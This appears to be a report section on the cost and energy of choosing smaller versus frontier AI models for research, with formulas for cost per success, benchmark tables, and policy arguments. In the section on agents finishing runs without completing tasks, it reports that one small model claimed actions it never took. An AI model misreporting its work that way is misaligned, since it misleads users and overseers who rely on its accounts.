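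A formal test is also unnecessary when a researcher reads and corrects every answer anyway, as with a draft letter. Tasks with many steps, where one failure can waste a whole run, need a different calculation. Sometimes an ordinary test is impossible. If only 20 of the 20,000 abstracts were relevant, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one, too few to estimate recall. The team would have to sample extra abstracts from those a keyword search finds and weight the results accordingly, or read all 20,000, which would take about 170 hours.

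Sharing the labels reduces the work of testing. A historian with Fraktur advertisements can start from the Basel results and check only a few pages of their own. Review teams gain less from sharing because each review has its own relevance criteria. They can reuse the code and most of the prompt, but they have to label a new sample for each review.

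## When a cheaper model costs more: failed attempts, retries and checking

An attempt with a weaker model usually costs less, but it fails more often, and someone has to find the failures. In a 2026 test on software problems, the cheapest of three models also cost the least per solved problem when checking was counted as free. When six minutes of a person's time was added to the cost of each attempt, the cheapest model cost three times as much per solved problem as the best one.

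### Cost per successful task

*Cost per successful task* is the cost of all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of tasks completed correctly. Suppose that one attempt costs $c$ in tokens, checking it costs $h$, and it succeeds with probability $s$ regardless of what happened before. The first attempt always takes place. The second takes place only if the first fails, which has probability $1-s$, the third only if both fail, and so on. The expected number of attempts is

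$$1 + (1-s) + (1-s)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{s}, \qquad\text{so the cost per success is}\qquad \frac{c+h}{s}$$

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula without the checking cost $h$, which favours weak models. If checking is free, a model that costs a tenth as much per attempt as another and succeeds half as often costs a fifth as much per success. As checking gets more expensive, the token price matters less, and the weak model ends up costing nearly twice as much per success.

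A cheaper, weaker model A and a stronger model B cost the same per success when

$$h^{*} = \frac{s_A c_B - s_B c_A}{s_B - s_A}$$

If checking an attempt costs more than $h^{*}$, B is cheaper. The success rates have to come from a checked sample of the researcher's own tasks.

### Three models on 48 software issues

In *Toward Sustainable Agentic AI*, Ruf, de Mailly Nesle and Detyniecki (2026) ran three models as agents on the first 50 problems of SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The agents could edit files and run code, and the benchmark's tests checked whether each fix worked. Two problems would not run with any of the models, which left 48. Three more timed out for Claude Opus 4.6, so its success rate is out of 45.

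The last column of the table adds $5 per attempt, which pays for six minutes of checking at $50 an hour.

| Model | Solved | Tokens per attempt | Cost per solved issue, free checking | With $5 of checking per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 25% | $0.12 | $0.49 | $20.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | $2.91 | $4.23 | $11.50 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 81% | $0.50 | $0.61 | $6.80 |

Even a little checking changes the cost ranking. GPT-4.1 mini is no longer cheaper than GPT-5.3-Codex once checking costs 4 cents, or about three seconds of work, and no longer cheaper than Opus at $1.47, or just under two minutes. This benchmark used ready-made tests for checking. A researcher whose analysis script has no tests has to read the code or compare its output with something known, which takes much longer than three seconds.

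The sample has only 50 issues, 44 of them from a single project, Django. The 95% intervals for the share of issues solved are 15% to 39% for GPT-4.1 mini and 68% to 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Even at the ends of those ranges that favour GPT-4.1 mini, each issue it solved would cost $13 with checking, compared with $8 for GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-4.1 mini is also an old model, and today's small models would probably solve more. Opus, the most expensive model, solved no issues that GPT-5.3-Codex missed, and it missed six that GPT-5.3-Codex solved.

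The study's emissions estimates are still lowest for the small model, GPT-4.1 mini, at 0.5 g of CO₂e per solved issue, compared with 1.7 g for GPT-5.3-Codex and 2.8 g for Opus. But they cover only output tokens, and input tokens made up over 99% of the total. By the energy factors of Llopis-Garcia and the Watershed white paper, reading 99 cached tokens takes three to five times as much energy as writing one, so the true figures are probably several times higher. Leaving out input also favours GPT-4.1 mini most, because it took 54 rounds per issue on average, against 39 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 24 for Opus, and so re-read its history more often. Ruf and colleagues say the ranking might change if they counted input.

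### Failures that repeat

The formula assumes that a retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt. In practice, a model tends to fail again on a task that is too hard for it.

Suppose that half of a project's tasks are easy and half are hard, and that a small model succeeds on 90% of attempts at the easy ones and 10% at the hard ones. It needs an average of 1.1 attempts to solve an easy task and 10 to solve a hard one, or 5.6 across all tasks. Calculating from its overall success rate of 50% would give only two. For a stronger model with success rates of 95% and 75%, the average is 1.19 attempts, and the overall rate gives 1.18. Using the overall rate therefore underestimates the small model's cost by a factor of almost three but hardly affects the estimate for the stronger one. Erol and colleagues calculate the cost for each problem separately and treat it as infinite if the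 model never solves that problem.

Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 500 software problems. All eight solved 230 of them, and all eight failed on another 100. Models generally used more tokens on the problems they failed. GPT-5 used under half a million extra tokens, while Kimi K2, an open-weight model, used about two million, probably because models can't reliably detect when they can't solve a task and keep rereading and retrying. When a model attempted the same problem four times, the most expensive attempts were no more accurate than the mid-priced ones and included more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. A spending limit per attempt would therefore cut off many runs that were going to fail anyway.

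How the agent retries also affects the cost. If the failed attempt stays in the agent's history, the model may repeat its mistake, for example by calling the same wrong web address again. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) proves, in a mathematical model of this effect, that clearing the history before each retry reduces the number of attempts needed. A researcher can do this by opening a new session, perhaps with a one-line note on what didn't work.

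Most researchers will give up after one or two failures and do the task themselves. If doing it themselves costs $L$, the average cost per task with one attempt by the model is $c + h + (1-s)L$, where $c$ is the cost of the attempt, $h$ is the cost of checking it and $s$ is the model's success rate. Suppose an issue takes a person an hour, which costs $50, and checking costs $5. The average is then $42.60 with GPT-4.1 mini, $23.50 with Opus and $14.90 with GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-4.1 mini, the weakest of the three, saves only 15% of the cost of doing everything by hand.

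Erol and colleagues made a similar comparison with models from 2024 and early 2025, letting a human expert take over wherever that was cheaper. On competition mathematics, the average problem cost $14.67 with the small GPT-4o mini and $2.03 with the reasoning model o3-mini. But for adding two-digit numbers, OpenAI's larger reasoning model o1 cost about 400 times as much as an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

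### Wrong answers that pass the check

Careless checking also lets more errors through when the model is weak. Suppose a person checking software fixes accepts one in ten of the bad ones. Out of 100 attempts, GPT-4.1 mini produces 25 good fixes and 75 bad ones, of which 7 or 8 get through, so 23% of the accepted fixes are wrong. With GPT-5.3-Codex and the same person checking, 2% are wrong. A laboratory that moves to a weaker model therefore needs to check more carefully to keep the same error rate in its results, and should use a higher $h$ in the formula.

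An agent can also finish a run without completing the task. In *Energy per Successful Goal*, Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave four open-weight models the same 30 conversations that required tools. IBM's Granite 8B finished every run but solved none of them. In the runs they inspected by hand, it had either written its tool calls as ordinary text or reported actions it never took. It would have ranked second-best of the four on energy per finished run.

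### Asking a small model to correct itself

A researcher can ask a small model to criticise and revise its own answer instead of paying for a larger one. Ruf and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 mini on two sets of 100 mathematics problems. The model solved each problem in the first call, criticised its solution in the second, and checked and revised it in each later call. They compared the results with a single answer to each problem from the larger GPT-4.1.

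| Model and number of calls | Correct, easier set | Cost per 1,000 problems | Correct, harder set | Cost per 1,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, 1 | 44% | $0.80 | 17% | $0.92 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, 2 | 52% | $1.77 | 29% | $2.05 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, 3 | 59% | $2.87 | 32% | $3.33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, 4 | 55% | $4.20 | 33% | $4.91 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, 5 | 57% | $5.72 | 33% | $6.67 |
| GPT-4.1, 1 | 60% | $3.81 | 33% | $4.50 |

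With three calls, the small model scored within a point of GPT-4.1 at about 25% lower cost. Further calls brought no clear gain, and from the fourth call on, the small model cost more than GPT-4.1. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the small model with three calls may still be noticeably worse than GPT-4.1, or slightly better.

The three calls produced 2.8 times the estimated emissions of a single call to the small model, but a third less than GPT-4.1. The estimate leaves out input tokens, which grew from 22% of the total with one call to 73% with five because each call includes the earlier answers.

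On the easier set, each correct answer cost 0.18 cents with one call, 0.49 cents with three and 0.64 cents with GPT-4.1. If wrong answers are easy to spot and discard, the single call is the best value. If they aren't, three calls improve accuracy at little extra cost. Erol and colleagues also tested self-correction and majority voting, and found that these methods seldom justified their cost.

### Models that use more tokens for the same answer

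Even when it succeeds, a model with a lower price per token can cost more because it uses more tokens. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the list prices of eight reasoning models with their actual costs on nine sets of tasks. In 55 of 252 comparisons (21.8%), the model with the lower list price cost more. Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 78% below that of GPT-5.2 but cost 22% more across all the tasks. On one competition problem that both models solved, Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749 reasoning tokens, compared with 461 for GPT-5.2.

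When Chen and colleagues left reasoning tokens out of the bills, 70% of the reversals disappeared. Their largest reversal, 28-fold, is less useful because it compares Gemini 3 Flash, which reasoned at length, with Claude Haiku 4.5, which apparently didn't. The largest gap they mention among models that reasoned is about sixfold.

Open-weight models' reputation for wordiness comes partly from Nous Research's 2025 study *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, in which they used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed models, and up to 10 times as many on simple factual questions. On those questions, the closed models' shorter answers often made up for their higher prices. The test was small, with five factual questions, six mathematics problems and a few logic puzzles. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b was a clear exception, as the most economical of all the models on the factual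 questions. On one mathematics problem it used 268 reasoning tokens, compared with 3,104 for DeepSeek-R1.

Later studies suggest that the developer matters more than whether the weights are open:

- In Chen and colleagues' tests, Google's closed Gemini 3 Flash used 209 million reasoning tokens, the open-weight Kimi K2.5 used 92 million and the closed Claude Opus 4.6 used 24 million. MiniMax-M2.5, an open-weight model, was the cheapest of the eight on eight of the nine sets of tasks.
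- In Bai and colleagues' tests, Kimi K2 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5, but so did the closed Claude Sonnet 4.5. The order of the models was much the same on the problems they all solved, so the difference wasn't due to some models attempting harder work.
- Size doesn't settle the matter either. Du, Kang and Zhu (2025), in *OckBench*, found that smaller models sometimes use more tokens than larger ones on the same task.

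Token use is hard to predict even for one model. Chen and colleagues found that the number of reasoning tokens used on the same question could vary 9.7-fold between runs, and Bai and colleagues found up to 30-fold differences in total tokens between agent runs on the same task. In Bai's study, the models' advance estimates of their own token use were also consistently too low. A trial run on 20 or 30 real tasks is a better basis for a budget than a model's own estimate.

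### Energy per successful goal

As with money, the energy needed per correct result is the energy per attempt divided by the success rate. Panigrahy and colleagues ran 11,621 small tasks on a PC, an Nvidia GB10 and an Apple computer. They added up the energy used in every attempt and divided the total by the number of correct results.

Ranking models by energy per correct result instead of energy per task changed which model came first in 6 of 14 rankings. TinyLlama, with 1 billion parameters, used the least energy per task in 8 of the 12 rankings that included it, but the least energy per correct result in only 2 of those 8. In the other 6, Qwen3, with 30 billion parameters, ranked first because it was right much more often. In all 14 rankings, the model that used the least energy per correct result also took the least time per correct result.

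They also compared an agent with a single call to the same model. An agent that uses ten times the energy per task can use less energy per correct result only if the single call fails on more than 90% of tasks. In all 41 comparisons where both approaches solved at least ten tasks, the agent used more energy per correct result, from 1.8 to 51 times as much. On 50 school-level mathematics problems, the agent used 4.8 times as much and solved 45, while the single call solved 48.

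An exact calculation gave the opposite result. Mistral 7B got it right in only 3 of 30 single calls. Running as an agent with a calculator, it needed 4% as much energy per correct result as it did with single calls. For a small model, a tool that does the hard step may be a better use of energy than more reasoning.

To measure the cost of retries, Panigrahy and colleagues forced some attempts to time out. On reasoning tasks, each failure added about as much energy as one complete attempt, while the energy per model call changed by less than 15%. A laboratory that monitors only the energy per call would therefore miss the retries. (The agent retried only after technical errors and never checked its answers. An agent that tests its own work might do better.)

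### Physics calculations that smaller models fail

Cheaper models still can't do some research tasks. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists, each with an answer that a program can check. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. Five agents with web access and the ability to run code each tried all 50 once. The last column of the table assumes half an hour of checking per answer at $50 an hour.

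| Model | Solved, out of 50 | Tokens (millions) | Bill for all 50 | Cost per solved problem | With $25 of checking per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 37 | $116 | $2.37 | $28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 211 | $240 | $5.23 | $32 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 607 | $95 | $2.79 | $40 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 1,026 | $37 | $1.39 | $48 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 972 | $312 | $14.84 | $74 |

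GPT-6 Astra solved all but one problem, which no model solved. The mid-tier Opus came close, while the two open-weight models, DeepSeek and GLM, solved about half or fewer. Some of the weaker models' mistakes would have been obvious to an expert. For example, Gemini and GLM took formulas for five dimensions from a paper and used them unchanged in a four-dimensional problem.

DeepSeek's bill was low even though it used 27 times as many tokens as Astra. If both models had Llopis-Garcia's energy factors for frontier models, Astra's 50 attempts would take about 2.3 kWh and DeepSeek's about 50 kWh. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash probably needs less energy per token, but it would have to need about a fortieth as much to match Astra's energy use per solved problem. The model that costs the least per solved problem may therefore use the most electricity.

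Each agent ran only once, so differences of a few problems mean little. GLM solved five more problems without web access than with it. Chandra and colleagues expect the weaker models to do better when a physicist guides and corrects the agent along the way. Checking was difficult even for the experts, who first marked several of Astra's answers as wrong, then found errors in their own solutions and accepted Astra's.

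Some physics work doesn't need a frontier model. On university coursework problems from the benchmark *Physics* (2025), Astra scores 90.4%, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 88.2% and the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B, with 27 billion parameters, 88.5%. But the gap between Astra and DeepSeek is two points on coursework and 44 points on research calculations, so a good score on textbook problems is weak evidence that a model can do research-level ones.

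Longer projects cost more and vary more. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests agents on complete physics research tasks, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting cost $26.91 per task on average. The median was $15.24 and one task in twenty cost over $90, so a budget based on the median would be far too small. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged $0.68. If checking were free, Astra would have to succeed about 40 times as often as Luna to cost less per success, but if checking cost $25 per attempt, about twice as often would be enough.

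### Trying a small model first

A *cascade* sends each task to a cheap model, checks the answer, and passes it to a stronger model only if the check fails. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) describes a well-known version, FrugalGPT, which learns when to accept an answer and when to try the next model. A cascade can also include different reasoning settings of one model, so a researcher could try a small model without reasoning, then with reasoning, and only then a frontier model. *Routing* chooses the model before any attempt, which avoids paying twice but requires a guess about how hard the task is.

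If the cheap model costs $c_1$ per attempt, the strong one costs $c_2$, each check costs $h$ and a share $a$ of the cheap model's answers pass, a cascade saves money when

$$a > \frac{c_1 + h}{c_2 + h}$$

For GPT-4.1 mini followed by GPT-5.3-Codex on the software issues, this threshold is 24.8% even if checking is free. GPT-4.1 mini solved 25%, so the cascade would save less than a tenth of a cent per issue. If checking costs $5, the threshold rises to 93%. When a person does the checking, a cascade seldom saves money unless the cheap model is nearly always right.

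On the physics problems, where a program checks the answers, trying DeepSeek first and using Astra only for the problems it fails would cost about $91 instead of $116. The real saving is probably smaller, because the problems that DeepSeek fails are likely to be expensive for Astra too. Waste from failed attempts is also easy to miss, according to tianpan.co's *Reasoning-Model Arbitrage* (2026), because billing dashboards total tokens by call, not by task.

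Cascades work best on large batches of short tasks with an automatic check. Screening the 20,000 abstracts costs $1.70 with the small model and $136 with the frontier model, but the benefit of a cascade depends on which abstracts the frontier model rechecks. With 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, the small model keeps 2,800 abstracts. Rechecking those costs $19 and removes many of the irrelevant ones, but it does not recover the 100 relevant papers that the small model rejected. Rechecking the 17,200 rejected abstracts instead would recover most of those papers, but it costs $117, so the cascade saves only about $17.

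A better design is to have the small model reject only abstracts that are clearly irrelevant and pass the rest to the larger model. If it can safely discard half of the abstracts, the whole job costs about $70. The team would have to check a labelled sample to confirm that the discarded half contains almost no relevant papers.

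## Arguments for and against requiring the least powerful adequate model

Several universities now advise researchers to choose a model no larger than the task needs. Wellcome, Cancer Research UK and the European Commission all have sustainability rules or guidance for research, but none of them requires this. The case for requiring it of individual researchers is weak, because most would save very little energy and would have to spend time on testing. There is a better case for university defaults, and for requiring researchers to report and explain their choice of model on very large jobs.

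### From Green AI to university guidance

The rule grew out of a complaint about how computer scientists build AI. Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, a position paper whose journal version followed in 2020, pointed out that the computation behind leading models had grown about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. They used the name *Red AI* for research that buys better results with more computation. By their formula, the cost of a result is proportional to

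$$E \cdot D \cdot H$$

where $E$ is the cost of processing one example, $D$ is the size of the training dataset and $H$ is the number of experiments that tune the model. Doubling all three multiplies the cost by eight, while the gains tend to shrink. Between two well-known image-recognition models, for example, 35% more computation improved accuracy by 0.5%.

Schwartz and colleagues sampled 60 papers from three leading conferences and found that 75% to 90% of them, depending on the conference, aimed to improve accuracy. They wanted authors to publish a "price tag" for each result and reviewers to give credit for efficiency. They didn't want to ban expensive research and described Green AI as "a valuable *option* not an exclusive mandate".

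A later systematic review, also titled *Green AI* (2025), found that most writers still start from the earlier paper's definition. But the rule for people who only use models applies the idea to a different decision, which model to use. Everyone can copy a more efficient training method once a computer scientist finds it, whereas a historian who picks a small model saves only the energy of that one job.

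Albornoz and Norori (2025), in *Considerations on the environmental impact of AI in science*, a paper for the International Science Council, extend the idea to scientists in general. They favour small models built for specific tasks and connect this to *energy sufficiency*, which means deliberately using less energy as well as using it more efficiently. They also say the trade-offs of smaller models need more research.

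University guidance is shorter and more direct:

- Loughborough University's *Be Environmentally Responsible* tells people to evaluate whether they need AI at all, then to choose the model that best fits the task, "balancing performance and energy use".
- University of Leeds' *How Green Is Your Workflow?* suggests asking whether a smaller or existing model could achieve the same result, and whether the expected benefit justifies the extra computation.
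- LaManque, in *Ethical Guidelines for Use of AI in Environmental Research*, published by an ethics centre at Santa Clara University, comes closest to the full rule. Environmental researchers should use smaller or more specialised models, and should avoid AI where it brings no significant benefit.

None of the three explains how to test a smaller model or how much worse it can perform and still be adequate. Loughborough's wording would even allow a frontier model if someone judged that it offered a better balance.

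Such guidance usually gives upper limits for the savings. The University of Leeds tells researchers that smaller, task-specific models can cut energy use by up to 90%, a figure from a UNESCO report. According to IBC, a broadcasting industry site, that figure is for several measures combined. Da Silva Barros and colleagues estimated that switching models would save 65.8% on average.

### What funders and conferences ask for in 2026

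- **Wellcome**, a British charity that funds health research, expects applicants to use "the most sustainable approach they can access" and to explain in the application how they have done so. Wellcome's *Environmental sustainability funding policy* mentions the energy that data-heavy research uses to store data and train models, but has no rule on which model to use.
- **Cancer Research UK** has required a laboratory sustainability certificate from many lead applicants since 1 January 2026. It only encourages them to consider sustainability when they choose computing resources, according to The Embassy of Good Science's *Cancer Research UK*. Cancer Research UK's *Environmental sustainability in research* exempts applicants who do no laboratory work, because certificates for other settings are still in development.
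- **UKRI**, the British government's research funder, is piloting a set of practical actions and a certificate for research groups, as UKRI's *Environmentally sustainable research practice* describes.
- **The European Commission** asks researchers to aim at minimising the environmental impact of generative AI, by judging whether to use a tool, which one suits the task best, and how to prompt it effectively. This advice comes from the European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026), whose third version dates from May. It is non-binding, and the tool that suits a task best may well be a frontier model.
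- **CVPR**, a leading computer vision conference, made a form on computing resources mandatory for every 2026 submission. Authors have to describe only their hardware, which takes about five minutes. The questions about how much computation they used are optional, and the form has no effect on acceptance, according to CVPR.

The University of Cambridge's *Wellcome and Cancer Research UK sustainability requirements* tells staff that the two charities' rules mainly affect wet-lab research. A computational biologist who runs AI agents all day could therefore meet the binding rules without trying a smaller model.

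Wellcome applies a least-adequate rule to other equipment. Under this rule, laboratories should set ultralow freezers no colder than −70°C, or warmer if that works as well, and should use the smallest plastic consumables that are adequate. A laboratory can set its freezer once, but the same rule for AI models would require a new test for each kind of work, because a model that is adequate for screening abstracts may be useless for reading manuscripts.

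### Savings across a field

The most common argument for the rule is that small savings add up across many researchers. They do, but most of those researchers have very little to cut in the first place. The table's figures are based on the average US electricity grid.

| Activity | kg of CO₂e |
|---|---|
| Screening 20,000 abstracts once on a frontier model, without reasoning | 1.6 |
| 20 exchanges about documents every working day for a year | 1.4–2 |
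| Hausfather's agent use for a year | 370 |
| One economy return flight, San Francisco to New York | about 740 |
| The same flight with contrails and other secondary effects | at least 1,100 |
| A typical American petrol car for a year | about 4,600 |

The flight and car figures follow from Hausfather's comparisons in The Climate Brink. Albornoz and Norori cite an estimate of over 100 tonnes for training large scientific models such as AlphaFold, equivalent to about 270 years of Hausfather's agent use.

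Any saving would come mainly from the heaviest users. Ten people who run agents as heavily as Hausfather use about 11,000 kWh a year, while a thousand people who chat about documents every working day use 4,000 to 6,000 kWh in total.

Suppose that 5,000 of the 100,000 academics in OpenAI's free programme used agents that heavily. Hausfather estimates that small models use perhaps five to seven times less energy per token than frontier ones. If all 5,000 could move all their work to small models, they would avoid roughly 1,500 tonnes of CO₂e a year. That is about 300 kg each, or one cross-country return flight every two and a half years. The saving is worth having, but this figure is probably an overestimate, because small models fail at some of the work and then need more attempts.

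The rule's wording is also a problem, because the least powerful model isn't always the one that uses the least energy. *AI environmental impacts and responsible use* cites an estimate that GPT-4o mini used about 20% more energy than the larger GPT-4o because it ran on older chips. Even a rule based on energy use would be hard to follow for closed models, because their developers don't publish energy figures.

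### Whether the savings last

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because cheaper power found new uses. Economists call the general pattern the *rebound effect*. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) measures it as

$$\text{rebound} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{actual reduction in energy use}}{\text{expected reduction}}\right) \times 100\%$$

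Suppose a laboratory switches to a model that uses a fifth of the energy per token and expects to save 80%. If it then processes three times as many tokens, it uses 60% of the original energy and saves 40%, a rebound of 50%. At five times as many tokens, the rebound is 100% and the laboratory saves nothing. Beyond that, the switch raises energy use, which economists call *backfire*.

Estimates for whole economies tend to show rebound but not backfire. In one simulation the paper reviews, a 5% improvement in efficiency led to a rebound of 30% in the short run and 50% in the long run, so energy use fell by 3.5% and 2.5% respectively. An estimate for Spain put the long-run rebound at 87%.

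Computing has become more efficient, but its total energy use has still risen. Between 2010 and 2018, the work done by the world's data centres grew more than fivefold while their energy use rose by only about 6%, according to the University of Leeds. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) gives less favourable figures, with a 340% rise in workload and a 20% to 70% rise in energy use. Without the efficiency gains, energy use would have grown several times faster, unless the lower cost drew in the extra work.

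Efficiency gains don't seem to be reducing AI's total energy use. Hausfather notes that chips do about 150 times as much calculation per joule as in 2016, yet AI's total energy use shows no sign of falling. *Expert Assessment* (2025) reports Meta's finding that its electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, because the gains encouraged new uses. Rising demand alone doesn't prove that efficiency caused the increase, because better models would have attracted more users anyway.

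*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that even a further tenfold gain in hardware efficiency and a thousandfold gain in software efficiency would probably go into deeper reasoning and larger deployments. By contrast, *Is the Future of AI Green?* (Viseur and Jullien, 2026) responds to alarming forecasts in general by arguing that companies optimise their products as an industry matures, mainly to save money, and that this can also reduce the environmental impact.

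When a researcher switches to a cheaper model, the rebound depends on whether there is more work to do. The screening job costs $136 on a frontier model, which would pay for 80 such jobs on the cheapest small models. Running all 80 would use 11 to 16 times as much electricity as the one frontier job, by Hausfather's ratio. But 80 jobs would cover 1.6 million abstracts, and no review has that many. Full-text reading could expand more, since a team can go from reading a sample of papers to reading all of them.

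Agent work has the most room for use to grow, though people's time limits it. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) points out that the Jevons analogy is not a law, and that the outcome depends partly on the other costs of each use. When someone has to check every result, a cheaper model lowers only part of the cost.

A researcher on a flat-fee plan pays the same after switching to a smaller model, so no price cut encourages extra use. The provider may still use up the energy saved. Anthropic was so short of capacity in the third quarter that it bought $5.0 billion of compute at short notice. When capacity is that short, any chips one user frees up will probably serve another customer within minutes.

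Rebound therefore weakens the rule as a way of cutting AI's total electricity use. The researcher still gets the same result from less energy, and any extra work that the savings pay for may be valuable. Rebound strengthens the case for asking whether the task needs AI at all, as Loughborough does before model choice, because a task that nobody runs uses no electricity.

A limit or a tax would act on total use more directly. *Position* (2026) argues for taxing tokens to soften AI's effects on employment and inequality, and considers the objection that a tax would suppress the extra demand that cheap AI creates. That effect would be desirable to someone who wants to reduce electricity use. *Expert Assessment* also favours regulation that turns efficiency gains into lower total use. A research group cannot adopt either measure on its own.

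### Clean electricity

Hausfather thinks the source of the electricity matters most. He estimates that running his agents on largely clean power would cut his footprint by about 90%, from 370 kg a year to 37. Moving all the work to small models would cut it by 80% to 86%. That range is rough because he infers it from token prices, but the two measures look about equally effective for one person. Together they would cut the total to 5 to 7 kg. With clean power, switching to small models saves about 30 kg a year instead of 300, so the climate argument for the rule weakens as grids improve.

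The gap between the dirtiest and cleanest grids is much larger than the five- to sevenfold gap that Hausfather estimates between small and frontier models. Albornoz and Norori cite a factor of up to 30 between coal and renewables for training the same model, and My Green Lab, which certifies laboratories, gives a factor of over 70 between Australia and Switzerland. Most researchers who use rented models will see much smaller differences, such as the fivefold gap between the US average and Finland. Replacing a language model with simple machine learning, where that is good enough, can save far more, since it can need 50 to 25,000 times less energy, according to *AI environmental impacts and responsible use*.

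Researchers can choose a model in seconds, but few have a say in where it runs, which is mainly an option for institutions that buy access through a cloud company.

Moving work to a clean region may also cut emissions less than grid averages suggest. If the region's dams and reactors are already running at full output, a new load may cause a gas plant somewhere to run harder. For this reason, Hausfather wants data centres in places where both the average and the extra unit of electricity are low-carbon. Using less electricity avoids this problem. Data centres on clean grids also use local water and land. Brazil's grid gets nearly 90% of its electricity from renewables, but Albornoz and Norori report that people there worry about the water and forest that new data centres would take.

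### Access for poorly funded groups

Schwartz and colleagues wanted "any inspired undergraduate with a laptop" to be able to do good AI research. Small models help groups with little money, and Albornoz and Norori describe two examples. InkubaLM, a model with 0.4 billion parameters from the African laboratory Lelapa AI, covers five African languages as well as English and French, and beats larger models at judging the sentiment of a text. Researchers in Rwanda built a cholera detector for rural water sources that runs a compressed model on equipment as simple as a mobile phone. Unlike a frontier subscription, the detector works without an internet connection.

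Most poorly funded groups have an internet connection, however, and the argument is much weaker for them while free frontier plans last. Almost any group that can pay by card can also afford the cheapest small closed models, which cost $1.70 for the screening job.

A limit on model size wouldn't remove the advantages of rich laboratories either. At CVPR 2026, acceptance correlated strongly with the number of graphics cards that authors reported, according to mlhonk, in *CVPR 2026 Recap*, an attendee's account. The writer's explanation is that more cards allow more experiments, which raises the chance of finding something that works. (Richer groups also tend to have more staff and experience, so the cards may not be the cause.)

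A requirement could hurt the groups it is meant to help. Labelling 1,000 abstracts to test a model properly costs about $420, and a group without a research assistant has to do the labelling itself. Improving access is a good reason for funders to pay for small models in neglected languages and for universities to offer them, but it doesn't justify stopping a poor group from using a free frontier model.

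### Reproducibility and data protection

A laboratory that has downloaded a model's weights can still run that model in ten years, while a closed model becomes unavailable when its developer retires it. This is a strong argument for open-weight models, and people often use it for small models too. Nature's *Why scientists should lead the shift away from AI mega data centres* (2026) similarly argues that running publicly available models on local infrastructure would reduce AI's footprint and give researchers more control.

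Size and openness are separate, though. GPT-6 Luna is small and closed, so a study that uses it can't be repeated once OpenAI withdraws it. Kimi K3 is very large, but anyone can archive it, and a later researcher could rerun the analysis by renting the model from a host. Hardware links the two, because a laboratory that wants to run the model itself but can't spend $550,000 on a server has to choose a small one.

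Data protection is an even weaker argument for small models. The European Commission advises researchers not to upload unpublished or sensitive work to an external system without assurances that nobody will reuse it. It recommends that research organisations, where possible and necessary, provide tools that they govern themselves, hosted locally or in the cloud. A large model on a university server would meet this advice, and so might a closed model under a suitable contract. Researchers working with patient records that may not leave the building do need a local model, which will usually be small.

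These aims can also conflict with saving energy, because a local machine that serves one person at a time can use several times as much energy per token as a busy data centre. Cohen suspects that the server his history centre kept in a closet in the early 2000s was also less energy-efficient than the cloud services that later replaced such machines. A laboratory that hosts its own model for privacy should give privacy as the reason and not assume that it also saves energy.

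### Errors that nobody notices

The most serious objection to the rule is that it reliably saves a small amount of energy but risks undetected errors in the research, which could do very great harm.

In the screening example, a small model saves at most 1.6 kg of CO₂e and about $134. If the team later discovers errors and has to screen everything by hand, the work takes about 170 hours and costs about $8,300. The expected money saving disappears if using the small model raises the chance of this by 1.6 percentage points. One extra flight to a meeting to sort out the problem would cancel the emissions saved by over 450 such reviews. An undetected error is worse, since other people may rely on the published result.

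Defenders of the rule can reply that it requires an adequate model, so a team whose small model spoils the result has not followed it. This fully answers the objection in principle, but researchers have to test whether a model is adequate, and a poor test can pass one that isn't. A team that wants to comply may also be tempted to lower its pass mark after seeing the small model's score.

Requiring researchers to show that a model is adequate could improve research, because many people trust a frontier model without measuring its errors, and the rule would make them measure. A small model with a known error rate is safer than a frontier model that nobody has checked. But this argument only supports requiring the test, whichever model the team then uses.

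### A duty on individuals

Knowing about AI's environmental impact may not be enough to make researchers choose smaller models without a requirement. *Environmental researchers know the impact of AI* (Times Higher Education, 2026) describes how three University of Exeter researchers studied the ways environmental researchers reconcile AI with their values. Participants generally knew about AI's environmental impact, but this rarely led to lasting changes. A few used smaller models on local machines. Most placed the responsibility on universities and funders, technology companies, or colleagues who supposedly used larger models. They rarely defined what counted as a larger model.

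Some of the reasons researchers give for not using the least powerful adequate model are reasonable. Individual researchers can't see how much energy their requests use, and they don't choose the data centre or write the promotion criteria. For a one-off job, testing a smaller model can cost more than it saves.

LaManque applies several ethical theories, which give different answers. On a rights-based view, pollution that damages someone's health is a wrong that the benefits of research don't simply cancel, so people aren't excused because their share of it is small. On a utilitarian view, which compares total benefits and harms, a researcher shouldn't spend four hours on a test to avoid 1.6 kg of CO₂e. LaManque also concedes that researchers may not know where the data centres are or whom they affect, which makes a duty to particular people hard to act on.

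Both views support steps that sacrifice almost nothing, such as turning off reasoning mode for simple jobs, sending routine searches to a small model and not starting agents for trivial questions. Hausfather, who sends simple tasks to smaller models, contrasts using five agents on a hard research problem with using them to settle a bar bet. He also says restraint by heavy users won't change the overall trend.

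### A default set by the institution

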